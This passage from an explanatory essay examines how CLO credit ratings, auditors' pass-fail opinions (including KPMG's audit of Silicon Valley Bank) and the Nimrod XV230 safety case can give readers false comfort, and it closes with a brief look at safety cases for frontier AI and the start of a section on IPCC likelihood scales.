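Pollanen is less reassured by this record than the industry is. In early 2009, the loans behind AAA tranches were briefly worth 85% of what the tranches were owed, and the holders were repaid because prices recovered. In June 2020, early in the pandemic, the AAA tranches in 12.5% of reporting CLOs were, according to S&P's model, unable to withstand the defaults that a AAA tranche should survive. The agencies used their own judgement to keep the ratings. No AAA losses followed, so the judgement may have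 been right, but a buyer who believed that the grade came from the model would have been mistaken.

A record without failures is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. An investigator would need about 30,000 independent tranches with no failures to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 fail. CLO tranches are not independent, because CLOs hold loans to many of the same companies and go through the same recessions. Most of the record since 2010 comes from good years. The loans have also changed, and about 90% now lack the clauses that let a lender step in when a borrower's finances deteriorate, up from about 20% in 2007.

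Investors price the two kinds of AAA differently. In January 2026, AAA CLO tranches paid 0.98 percentage points over a short-term benchmark rate, while AAA company bonds paid 0.34 points over government bonds. The benchmarks differ, and CLOs are also harder to sell quickly, so only part of the gap reflects a greater risk of loss. A higher yield also doesn't prove that buyers have studied the risk. Senior CDO tranches offered attractive yields before the crisis too, but Coval and colleagues report that these were far too low to compensate for the risk of losses in a downturn.

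## The company auditor's pass-fail opinion

Companies that sell shares to the public publish annual accounts, which include a balance sheet, statements of income and cash flow, and pages of notes. Their managers prepare the accounts, and an outside audit firm examines them and gives an opinion. An audit opinion mostly concerns the past, whereas a credit rating is a forecast. The auditor can inspect contracts, invoices and bank confirmations that already exist, so the evidence is usually far better than what the rating agencies had for mortgage securities. Problems arise when readers take the opinion as a judgment of whether the company is safe, which is a different question.

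### What a clean opinion covers

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, prescribes most of the report's wording. Under its standard *AS 3101*, an auditor who gives a clean ("unqualified") opinion writes that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's position and results under a named set of accounting rules. The auditor also states that it planned the work to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement from error or fraud. Reasonable assurance is the higher of the profession's two levels of assurance.

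Most of the opinion's limits are in its wording. A misstatement is material if it is large enough to affect a reasonable investor's decision, so the accounts can still contain smaller errors. Auditors examine evidence "on a test basis", which means they check samples. They also judge the accounts against the accounting rules, which sometimes let a company list an asset at more than it would sell for today. Auditors must look for fraud that would materially distort the accounts, but a skilled forger can deceive a competent auditor. The opinion does not assess how well the managers run the company.

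The three other opinions are much rarer. An auditor gives a qualified opinion if the accounts are fair except for a specific problem, and an adverse opinion if the problem is so pervasive that the accounts as a whole are misleading. If the auditor cannot get enough evidence to decide, they issue a disclaimer.

The company's survival is a partial exception. US auditors must evaluate whether there is substantial doubt that the company can keep operating for the 12 months after it issues its accounts, as The Wall Street Journal (2023) explained. An auditor who has such doubt adds a "going concern" paragraph, but the opinion can still be clean. If a clean opinion has no such paragraph, readers can infer that the auditor did not conclude there was substantial doubt, but not that the company is financially sound.

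These paragraphs seem to carry information. *The art of conversation* (Minutti-Meza, 2021), a review of research on audit reports, cites work in which adding them to statistical models of default improved the predictions. It also cites a study that attributed most of the fall in share prices around such warnings to bad earnings the companies announced at the same time.

### The expectation gap

Carl Liggio introduced the term "expectation gap" in 1974 for the difference between what accountants and the users of accounts expect from an audit. In 1978 the Cohen Commission, which the American accountants' institute had set up, concluded that the gap was real and that the profession bore more responsibility for it than users did. Later researchers traced the gap to three causes. Some users want things no audit could deliver, such as a guarantee against fraud. Others want things an audit could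 reasonably include but the standards don't require. And auditors sometimes fail to follow adequate standards. Explaining audits better to users helps only with the first cause.

Minutti-Meza describes three studies from 2011 and 2012 that used focus groups, interviews and an experiment. All three found that users and auditors still held substantially different views of what an audit involves and achieves. An earlier review he cites concluded that the audit report had symbolic value but communicated little.

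Surveys from the same period asked investors what they would prefer. Bowlin, Pickerd and Rimkus (2025), in *The Merits of a Pass-Fail Audit Report*, collect several of the results. In a survey by the PCAOB's investor advisers, 45% of respondents supported an opinion with several levels, and 42% supported a score from 1 to 10 for how aggressive the managers' accounting was. Of the CFA Institute members who answered a 2011 survey, mostly investment professionals, 90% wanted auditors to assess the quality of the accounting as well as its acceptability. Other readers are content with less. Bowlin and colleagues cite a 2024 working paper on experienced users with the title *All I want to know is, can I get on the plane?*

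### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and the funds that invested in them. On 24 February 2023 KPMG, its auditor since 1994, gave a clean opinion on its accounts for 2022. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March, 14 days later.

Silicon Valley Bank had bought long-term bonds, which lost market value when interest rates rose. Accounting rules let a bank carry bonds at roughly what it paid for them if it intends and is able to hold them until they mature. Silicon Valley Bank carried $91.3 billion of bonds this way, although their market value was $76.2 billion. The $15.2 billion difference was almost as large as its shareholders' equity of $16.0 billion. If it had needed to sell these bonds, it would have lost nearly all of its equity, before any tax relief.

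All of this was public, and the market value appeared in brackets on the face of the balance sheet. Readers could also see that deposits had fallen from $189 billion to $173 billion during 2022, and that short-term borrowing had risen from $71 million to $13.6 billion. About 94% of deposits were uninsured, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March the bank sold all the bonds it had not committed to holding. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and had asked for another $100 billion by the following morning.

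| Question about the bank | What KPMG's report told a reader |
|---|---|
| Did the accounts follow US accounting rules? | Yes, in all material respects |
| Did the bank have effective controls over its financial reporting at the end of 2022? | Yes, in all material respects |
| Was it wise to hold so many long-term bonds? | Nothing |
| Could the bank survive a run by depositors? | Nothing directly, but KPMG added no going-concern paragraph |

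KPMG also had to list any "critical audit matters", the parts of the audit that needed especially difficult judgement. It listed one, the bank's allowance for loans that customers might not repay, which came to $636 million on loans and $303 million on loan commitments. It did not list the $15.2 billion shortfall on the bonds. KPMG could argue that this fits the definition, since looking up the price of a traded bond takes less judgement than forecasting which start-ups will default. But the bank could use the higher figure only if it was able to hold the bonds to maturity, and judging that was getting harder as deposits left.

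KPMG has defended the audit. According to City AM's *KPMG stands behind audit of Silicon Valley Bank*, Paul Knopp, the head of its US firm, said that the firm had considered all the available facts and that auditors "can't know with certainty" what will happen after they report. Fox Business' *Auditors didn't flag risks building up in banks* quotes a statement from the firm that an audit could not take account of unanticipated events or management actions after the date of the opinion.

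*This Industry Is a Joke* (2025), a report by the minority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, is much more critical. KPMG's lead partner told the staff that assessing a client's "risky or even reckless business strategy" was not the firm's responsibility. The day before KPMG finished the audit, it completed a checklist of circumstances that might threaten the bank's survival and identified none. The staff list at least six that they say KPMG knew about. They take no position on whether KPMG broke the auditing standards. KPMG told the staff that the bank's own regulators had thought the bank unlikely to fail.

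The criticism that KPMG should have judged the bank's investment strategy is the weaker one, because an audit doesn't include that. But KPMG had a duty to evaluate whether the bank could survive the next year, and it had years of access to the bank. If the staff are right about the checklist, a reader who took some comfort from the missing going-concern paragraph read the report correctly, and the audit was at fault.

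The courts have dealt with management and the auditor separately. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the parent company's reckless investment strategy had cost the bank more than $5 billion (Archer, 2026, *Judge Says Risky Investments Wipe SVB's $1.7B FDIC Claim*). That ruling does not contradict KPMG's opinion, because a company can report a reckless strategy accurately. The same month, a judge let investors add a claim against KPMG, finding that they had sufficiently alleged that it ignored red flags (Varona, 2026, *KPMG Must Face Beefed Up Investor Suit Over SVB Failure*). KPMG agreed in November to settle the case for $224.5 million (Claims Journal, 2026, *Investors Settle With KPMG Over Silicon Valley Bank Collapse*), but the settlement does not establish whether the audit fell short.

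It is also unclear how many people relied on the opinion. The Senate staff write that it left many depositors and investors with the impression that the bank was sound, but they cite only a newspaper article for this. Shareholders as a group were wary of the bank, whose stock market value had fallen from $44 billion in January 2022 to $17 billion in the weeks before the collapse.

### Why listed companies almost always pass

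PCAOB standards allow an auditor to fail a company's accounts, but the SEC will not accept failed accounts unless it makes an exception. Its policy dates from 1938 and rests on the view that accounts with a known material misstatement mislead investors, whatever warning the auditor attaches. Cipriano, Hamilton and Vandervelde (2017), as summarised by Bowlin and colleagues, found only eight public companies with qualified opinions between 2000 and 2015. Bowlin and colleagues therefore call the American system "must-pass".

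An auditor who finds a material misstatement can persuade the managers to correct the accounts, refuse to sign and expose the company to removal from the stock exchange, or give in and sign. Investors see the same clean opinion whether the auditor persuaded the managers or gave in. If auditors nearly always persuade them, the opinion is valuable even though every company gets one, because auditors have had the accounts corrected before publication. If auditors often give in, it is worth much less. Investors can't tell which is the case from the share of companies that pass.

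Cipriano and colleagues argue that the rule weakens the auditor's bargaining position with managers. Delisting would hurt both the auditor and the shareholders the auditor is supposed to protect, so managers may not believe the threat of it. A qualified opinion would be a milder and more credible threat. Other research that Bowlin and colleagues cite suggests that auditors sometimes let known errors stand.

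The SEC's position still has some merit. If companies could publish wrong figures with a qualification attached, newspapers and data services might repeat the figures without the qualification. Requiring companies to correct the figures avoids that problem, provided they do so.

### What the 2017 reform added

By 2017 the American audit report had barely changed since the 1940s. Investors complained that it contained almost nothing the auditor had learned. After more than six years of consultation, which produced 491 comment letters, the PCAOB adopted a longer report. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2017) describes the new report, which keeps the pass-fail opinion and adds critical audit matters and the year the auditor began working for the company.

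A critical audit matter must meet three conditions: the auditor told, or should have told, the audit committee (the directors who oversee the audit) about it; it concerns a material part of the accounts; and it involved "especially challenging, subjective, or complex" judgement by the auditor. For each matter, auditors must explain why it qualified, describe how they dealt with it, and point to the relevant part of the accounts. The rule has applied to the largest companies for financial years ending on or after 30 June 2019, and to most others since December 2020. Investment funds, brokers and many newly listed companies are exempt.

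The standard also requires a paragraph stating that these matters do not alter the opinion "in any way", and it forbids wording that might qualify or restrict the opinion. This ban is useful because auditors could otherwise avoid responsibility by hedging. But it also means that auditors can tell readers an estimate was hard to check, but cannot say that they are therefore less sure of the result or how much doubt remained.

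Britain went first, and since 2013 auditors of the main London-listed companies have had to describe the most significant risks of misstatement, the scope of their work, and the materiality threshold they applied. In 2015 the international standard-setter, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, introduced "key audit matters", the matters of most significance in the audit. By January 2020, 67 jurisdictions had adopted its rules. The materiality threshold, which US auditors don't have to publish, is the part of the British report closest to a margin of error, because it shows roughly how large a mistake the auditor would have tolerated.

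The same audit can look more or less difficult under different rules. Minutti-Meza compares two reports on Unilever's 2019 accounts. Under the American rules, the auditor listed two critical audit matters, both about tax. Under the international rules, it listed the same two as key audit matters, plus revenue, investments in subsidiaries, and intangible assets such as brands. British reports typically list three or four matters and American ones one or two. The CFA Institute's *Audit Reports and Auditor Transparency* says the American number has fallen short of expectations.

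Even a well-chosen key audit matter may not alert anyone. In its report on the 2016 accounts of Carillion, a large British contractor, KPMG listed contract revenue and goodwill among three key audit matters. After Carillion collapsed in 2018, both turned out to be central to the alleged irregularities. Minutti-Meza thinks the wording was unlikely to make investors look harder at the company's estimates. The rules encourage bland wording by discouraging auditors from revealing facts that the company has not published. Auditors also gain little from being frank, and risk a dispute with their client.

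### Whether readers use the extra paragraphs

Laboratory studies generally find that readers respond when an auditor's report flags specific difficulties in the accounts. Christensen, Glover and Wolfe (2014) gave non-professional investors a company's accounts with different audit reports. Those who read a critical audit matter about hard-to-value assets were more likely to change their investment decision than those who read a standard report or those who found the same information elsewhere in the annual report. It therefore apparently mattered that the warning came from the auditor. The effect shrank when the auditor also described how it had resolved the issue, which American auditors must now do in some form. In another experiment, eye tracking showed that readers turned sooner to the parts of the accounts that the auditor had flagged and gave them more attention.

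The University of Texas at Austin's *New 'Critical Audit Matters' Serve as Warning for Investors* summarises a study in which Steven Kachelmeier, Jaime Schmidt and Kristen Valentine showed mock reports to investors, financial analysts and lawyers. Readers had less confidence in the part of the accounts that the auditor had flagged, but their confidence in the accounts overall was about the same. This is close to what the PCAOB wanted, which was a warning about one area that doesn't reduce confidence in the rest. Readers also held the auditor less responsible if a misstatement was later found in the flagged area. The researchers call this a disclaimer effect, and Kachelmeier compares it to a product warning that shifts some of the risk to the buyer.

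The disclaimer effect could give auditors a reason to flag more and check less. In a German experiment that Minutti-Meza describes, auditors proposed smaller corrections to an estimate when they were going to report it as a key audit matter, as if the warning fulfilled part of their duty. Studies differ on whether a warning protects the auditor. Gimbar, Hansen and Ozlanski (2016) found that jurors held auditors more liable when the auditor had reported a critical audit matter. Kachelmeier and colleagues later attributed the difference in findings to how uncertain the measurement was.

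Evidence from stock markets is much less encouraging. One British study compared companies that had to adopt the longer report in 2013 with companies on London's junior market that did not, over the two years before and after the change. If the longer reports contained new information, share prices and trading volumes should have reacted more strongly when the adopting companies published them. The researchers found no such change, and the materiality threshold made no difference either. Another team searched the companies' earlier announcements by hand and found that investors already knew about the vast majority of the risks. Burke, Hoitash and colleagues found no detectable market reaction, on average, to critical audit matters at large American companies, either in their 2020 draft or in the version published in 2023. They did find that companies rewrote the notes the auditors had referred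 to, so the reform may have improved the accounts a little without anyone trading on the audit report.

Results from China were different. *Informativeness of the Expanded Audit Report* (Goh, Li and Wang, 2019) used the fact that companies listed in both mainland China and Hong Kong had to report key audit matters a year before companies listed only on the mainland. In data from 2014 to 2018, trading around the publication of annual reports rose after the change. Share prices also responded more strongly to earnings and moved less in step with the rest of the market, which suggests that investors were using more information about individual companies. The effects were larger for companies that were small, had few analysts or were not state-owned. Investors also downloaded more audit reports relative to annual reports.

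In the Chinese data, the researchers found little or no increase in abnormal returns over the three days around publication, the most direct measure of whether investors revalued a company. Trading can rise without a price change if some investors read the news as good and others as bad, but that is only one possible explanation. Another study, which used companies in Hong Kong and mainland China as comparison groups for each other, found no effect in either place. Minutti-Meza suggests that the choice of comparison group may explain part of the disagreement, because the studies that found an effect relied on about 90 companies listed in both markets.

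In *Do Chinese investors trust expanded audit reports?*, Goh explains the contrast with richer markets by saying that investors in those markets already have plenty of information. This fits the British finding that investors already knew about most of the risks, and the larger effects for companies that few analysts follow. It also helps explain why laboratory and market results differ. Participants in an experiment read a short file with few other sources, so a warning stands out, whereas a fund manager reads the same paragraph after months of earnings calls. The extra paragraphs therefore probably help the least-informed readers most, although those readers may also be the least likely to open the report.

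### An experiment with graded opinions

Many investors would like to replace the pass-fail opinion with a grade. Bowlin and colleagues tested the idea with an online game played for real money. They recruited 264 people from a website for paid research participants and sorted them into 88 groups of three. In each group, one person played the manager, one the auditor and one the investor for six rounds.

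At the start of a round, the manager learns the true value of an asset, a number from 1 to 100, and proposes reporting that value or a higher one. The auditor sees the proposal and a 40-point range that contains the true value. The auditor can accept the proposal or reject it and suggest a lower value, with a 5-point penalty for each rejection. After three rejections, the round ends and the manager and auditor both lose 50 points, which represents delisting. If they agree, the investor sees the reported value and the auditor's opinion, then decides how many of 100 points to invest.

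The true value is also the percentage chance that the investment succeeds. If it succeeds, the investor gets back 1.5 times the stake, and otherwise loses the stake. With v as the true value divided by 100, the expected gain on each point invested is:

0.5 × v − 1 × (1 − v) = 1.5v − 1

This is positive when v exceeds two thirds, so an investor who cares only about the average payoff should invest everything if the true value is 67 or more, and as little as possible otherwise. The manager receives whatever the investor stakes and so wants a high reported value. The auditor loses points for each point of difference between the reported value and the true one. An investor who loses can also divide a 20-point penalty between the manager and the auditor, as a substitute for a lawsuit.

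The groups differed only in what the auditor could report. In the must-pass version, every value that reached the investor came with the opinion "reasonable". In the pass-fail version, the auditor could also choose "not reasonable". In the graded version, the auditor rated how reasonable the value was on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the points that each investor withheld from a good asset or staked on a bad one.

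| Result | Must-pass | Pass-fail | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 30 | 28 | 30 |
| Extra points invested for each extra point of reported value | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Average investment when the true value was 81 | 63.4 | 65.8 | 54.3 |
| Average investment when the true value was 28 | 27.1 | 30.1 | 39.7 |
| Points in the wrong place, out of 100 | 36.5 | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Investors with the graded report made the worst decisions, even though a ten-point scale can carry more information than a pass. They staked less on the good assets and more on the bad ones. The published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 11 points for the difference between the graded and must-pass versions. The reported values were practically the same in all three versions, so the investors' mistake was in how they used the reports.

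Investors mistook the auditor's rating of the reported value for a rating of the asset. A rating of 10 on a reported value of 30 means that the asset is worth about 30, which makes it a bad investment. Yet investors staked about 3.7 points more for each step up in the rating, whether the reported value was high or low. Auditors tended to give their best ratings to low, cautious values, so the ratings shifted investment from good assets to poor ones.

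Investors seem to have handled a plain "not reasonable" opinion better. It cut their stake by about 25 points when the reported value was high and made no clear difference when the value was low, which is the right pattern. The statistical evidence for this is weak, though (p = 0.12 in the main test; the usual threshold is 0.05).

The pass-fail version also did not beat must-pass. Bowlin and colleagues conclude that regulators could let auditors issue failing opinions without harming investors. But given the same standard errors, pass-fail could be about 5 points better or worse than must-pass, so the game was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. A side result may matter more for the must-pass rule. Auditors who could fail a value did so 20% of the time, yet the values were no higher than in the must-pass version. The researchers infer that must-pass auditors were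 approving values they considered unreasonable, as Cipriano and colleagues feared.

### How far the game applies to real audits

The participants were not professional investors, and the game called the auditor a "verifier" to keep them from acting a part. About 56% of the people who played investors had invested before, and they did no better with the graded report than those who had not. Six rounds of practice did not remove the problem either, since the difference between the versions was still clear in the last three. Fund managers who read audit reports for a living might learn to use a grade properly, but small shareholders, the investors the SEC most wants to protect, might not.

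The game also gave any audit opinion little chance to be useful. Average reported values were close to the true ones, for example 74 against 72 in the first round of the must-pass version. An investor who ignored the auditor and staked everything whenever the reported value exceeded 66 would usually have chosen correctly. The rating could therefore add little, and it could easily distract investors. A real audit opinion matters most when managers have badly inflated the accounts and readers cannot tell, which rarely happened in the game.

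The researchers' definition of a good decision is also strict. With a true value of 72, the expected gain is only 8% and the investor has a 28% chance of losing the whole stake, so many sensible people would hold some money back. The researchers found that differences in appetite for risk did not explain their results, so the strict definition affects how bad the decisions appear more than which report did worst.

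The game tested a bare number on a scale that defined only its two ends. Nobody told the investors what a 6 meant, how often assets with a 6 turned out to be overvalued, or that the rating applied to the reported figure and did not by itself show whether to buy. An auditor could instead report that the true value probably lay between 60 and 75, which an investor could compare directly with the 67 needed to break even. Bowlin and colleagues did not test such a report.

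## The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It should give readers the reasoning behind its conclusion, while a credit rating or a clean audit opinion gives them little of it. The main claim might be that an aircraft is safe for long patrols over the sea. The authors divide this claim into smaller ones, typically that they have identified each hazard and brought it under control. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, such as test results, inspection records or calculations.

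The top claim holds only if all the claims beneath it hold. An uncontrolled hazard, such as a likely fire beside a fuel tank, makes an aircraft unsafe even if its 59 other hazards are controlled. Readers therefore learn little from the amount of finished work in the file and need to know what is unfinished.

Before 1974, British workplace safety law consisted mostly of detailed rules for particular industries, and regulators could not update them fast enough to keep up with technology. Under a safety case regime, the operator has to identify its own risks and show how it manages them. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, British nuclear sites have needed safety cases since 1965, and offshore oil platforms have needed them since soon after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry into the disaster,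 described a safety case as the means by which an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities". The Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002.

### The loss of XV230

The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force (RAF) had flown since 1969. Hot-air ducts, at around 400 degrees, ran through a bay next to one of its fuel tanks, and fuel could leak or overflow into that bay. The manufacturer fitted the first duct in about 1969, added to the duct system in about 1979, and installed permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989.

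On 2 September 2006, the Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, minutes after refuelling in the air. The fire was in a bay that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded, and all 14 people on board died.

The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that the safety case had been the best opportunity to find the danger. He wrote that if the people who prepared it had worked with proper skill and care, they would have identified the fire risk and the aircraft would not have been lost.

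### Who wrote, checked and accepted the case

Work on the Nimrod safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from Haddon-Cave's review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Haddon-Cave blames three organisations in the review's executive summary, which is reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

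| Organisation | Its part in the safety case | What Haddon-Cave found |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, the manufacturer | Wrote the first two phases | Left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified" |
| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Independent adviser | Signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports |
| The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team | Customer, and author of the third phase | Did not read the reports carefully, and rated the fatal hazard "Tolerable" |

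An open hazard is one that nobody has yet shown to be under control, and an unclassified hazard is one with no risk rating. Some hazards were both, so the two percentages cannot be added to give a total of 70%. One of these was H73, the fire risk from the hot ducts.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had completed the task properly and they could sign it off. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved, many of them with only a vague recommendation for "further work". QinetiQ's representative was poorly briefed and asked no intelligent questions. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. One of his recommendations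 was to discourage PowerPoint, because it led audiences to watch rather than think.

BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) apologised unreservedly and accepted full responsibility for "a number of failings" in how the company had applied its internal procedures, which is a much milder description than deliberate non-disclosure.

The project team then used BAE Systems' work to decide what to do about the remaining hazards. It rated H73 "Tolerable", a rating Haddon-Cave says was plainly wrong, and the fleet went on flying with hot ducts and fuel in the same bay. In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The safety case was not finished for another four months, so there was still time to reconsider the ducts.

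The senior officer who had led the project team later told the inquest that, with hindsight, the Nimrod would not have been passed as safe to fly. (Users of an aviation forum copied the BBC's report of his evidence into the thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*.)

### Why a finished document was enough

Everyone involved knew what a safety case was supposed to contain. Because the ministry had paid for one and BAE Systems had delivered one, it was easy to assume that somebody had done the analysis. At the handover, people relied on the name of the method and the existence of the reports rather than on what the reports contained.

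QinetiQ's signature made this worse, because it suggested that a second organisation had checked the work. An adviser who signs without reading will sign a bad safety case as readily as a good one, so the signature is no evidence of safety. It was also unclear what QinetiQ was supposed to check, because it never clarified its role and the project team never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case.

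Anyone who read the reports closely could probably have discovered the problem, since BAE Systems had marked the hazards as open. With the AAA mortgage securities, even a careful buyer lacked the data to check the grade. BAE Systems kept quiet about the scale of the gaps, but the project team had the reports. The Human Factors 101 article *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the ministry as failing to be an "intelligent customer", one able to judge what it is buying.

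The authors had also assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave found a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. A long record is some evidence of safety, but this one was weaker than it looked. The permanent refuelling equipment had been in use for only about 12 years when work on the safety case began. The aircraft were getting older, and the RAF had been flying them harder since the late 1990s, so much of the record came from younger aircraft under lighter use. The record also included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, which were signs of the danger but which people had come to accept as normal.

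Engineers who believe an aircraft is safe will look for documents that confirm it. Haddon-Cave called many military safety cases "archaeological" exercises, in which the authors dug up decades-old design papers and described the aircraft as its designers had intended it. Goal Structuring Notation, a common way to draw a safety case as a diagram, can also encourage this search for confirmation. It puts the conclusion that the system is safe in a box at the top and the supporting claims below, so an author who starts from that box can fill in the rest without asking what might make the system unsafe. Haddon-Cave had seen such diagrams that were yards long, and warned that their complexity gave false comfort.

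The air and ground crews at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, were the people most likely to object, but they had no part in preparing the safety case and hardly any of them knew it existed. According to Lord Cullen's description of a safety case, they should have used it to demonstrate the aircraft's safety to themselves.

### How much of the blame belongs to the safety case

Haddon-Cave's claim that a proper safety case would have prevented the accident is plausible, but it is a judgement about events that did not happen. Most of the wreckage disappeared, so investigators had to work from photographs and recordings. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling, with a leaking coupling as the second possibility. This uncertainty barely weakens his argument, because he had no doubt that the hot duct ignited the fuel. A proper assessment of hazard H73 should have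 led engineers to the duct however the fuel escaped.

It is less certain that the ministry would have acted in time. Chapter 13 of *The Nimrod Review* describes years of cuts and reorganisation at the Defence Logistics Organisation, which supported aircraft in service and had a target of cutting costs by 20% in five years. A 1998 report had already warned of low staffing and declining experience in the Nimrod force. The project team delegated management of the safety case to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision. A clearer document would have helped its readers, but would not have given them more time or expertise.

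### Shorter documents that start from the risks

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", so that authors would begin with the dangers instead of assuming safety. He recommended one case for each type of aircraft, supported by a single register of risks. He wanted each case to be succinct, proportionate and easy to understand, with few documents. The ministry's own staff would write it, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

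He also endorsed advice from two safety engineers at the University of York, John McDermid and Tim Kelly. They thought a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", rather than that "the system is safe", and should point out where more work is needed. This proposal is the most relevant to what went wrong at the handover, because a one-page summary that began with the number of open hazards would have been hard to present as finished work.

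Some of the other recommendations are less convincing. Writing the case in-house would bring in people who know the aircraft, but the ministry's own team decided to rate H73 "Tolerable". In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave said the case had been "entirely outsourced", which omits the team's third phase and makes his remedy look stronger than it is.

Haddon-Cave proposed defining a Risk Case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP", which is shorter but not obviously clearer. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that reducing the risks further would cost far more than it was worth. Haddon-Cave himself wrote that the coroner had misunderstood the term and had recommended grounding the Nimrod fleet as a result.

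### What the ministry changed

Haddon-Cave said in another speech, *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary), that the government had accepted almost all of the review's 84 recommendations. The UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records that ministers planned a new military aviation authority, changes to how airworthiness is managed, and a different relationship with industry. Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's purchasing and support organisation, counts the creation of the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator, among the review's most significant results.

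The new Military Aviation Authority kept the name "safety case". Its *RA1205 Issue 8* requires an "Air System Safety Case" for every aircraft on the military register, together with a report that explains it. The authority still defines a safety case as a compelling case that the aircraft "is safe". Its manual gives the operator the main responsibility and uses the Nimrod as the example in a chapter on common pitfalls. Ministry of Defence guidance treats the review, approval and authorisation of a safety case report as separate steps, and has a section on what to do if the conclusion is that a system is not safe enough.

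People continued to produce poor safety cases after these changes. According to the manual, a safety case was "all too often" only a store of evidence, with nothing to connect the evidence to the claim of safety. In its audits, the authority found that people poorly understood how to develop and use a good safety case. It commissioned a study of the problem, which reported in October 2016, seven years after the review.

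### Whether the method itself is at fault

Haddon-Cave blamed the way people had used safety cases. He told the nuclear engineers that the method was "invaluable" and "here to stay" because it gives people a structure for finding and reducing risks. He added that it could also become a "comfort blanket".

Bad execution explains much of what went wrong with the Nimrod safety case. No method works if the author hides the gaps and the adviser does not read the reports. But Haddon-Cave found similar faults across military safety cases, and Lord Cullen had heard many of the same complaints during his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Witnesses told him that outside consultants wrote safety cases with little help from staff, and that auditors followed paper trails without checking what happened on the ground. Since both industries misused safety cases in similar ways, the method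 is probably hard to use well.

The record of failures cannot show whether safety cases work, however, because inquiries examine them after disasters and nobody counts the accidents that good ones prevented. The alternatives also have drawbacks. Detailed rules are easier to check but quickly fall behind new technology, which is why British regulators moved away from relying on them. Other regulators have kept using safety cases while trying to learn from the Nimrod. ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, lists the Nimrod review's criticisms in an appendix to its guide for inspectors.

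### Safety cases for AI

AI researchers and developers have begun to adopt safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them for the most advanced AI models and describes how other industries use them to decide whether to build, deploy or license a system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) returns to the method's foundations in older safety-critical industries. OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September 2026. A month earlier, the company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

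The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case could inspect a finished aircraft, but developers writing a safety case to decide whether to start a training run cannot yet test the resulting model. They will have to rely partly on earlier models, and may be tempted to reason that the next one is safe anyway because the earlier ones caused no disaster.

The stated setting is also harder to define. *Safety cases for frontier AI* points out that it will often be a widespread release in which many people can use the model in open-ended ways. Developers also update models, so a safety case for one version may not apply to the next.

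Haddon-Cave's advice to write the safety case in-house would help less with AI than with military aircraft. The RAF operated the Nimrod, and its crews had every reason to want the truth. An AI company's staff know the model best, but the company also profits from releasing it. Its safety case therefore needs an outside reader with enough time, access and expertise to find the gaps. An adviser who signed it after only attending the presentation would repeat QinetiQ's mistake.

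*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) offers a partial remedy in its checklist of "defeaters", or reasons a safety argument might fail. One item is whether developers have looked for evidence against their own safety claim, a question neglected in the Nimrod safety case. Developers could tick that item as carelessly as QinetiQ signed the Nimrod reports, so their answer would be more useful if they also described what they looked for and what they found.

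## Likelihood words and confidence ratings in climate and intelligence reports

The "Tolerable" rating on the Nimrod's fire hazard gave readers no indication of how sure its authors were. Climate scientists and American intelligence analysts have both tried to express how sure they are in standard words. Each group defines its terms in advance, so that "likely" should mean the same thing in all its reports. Both also try to separate how probable an event is from how well supported that judgment is.

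### The IPCC's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, reviews published climate research for governments. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales for IPCC authors.

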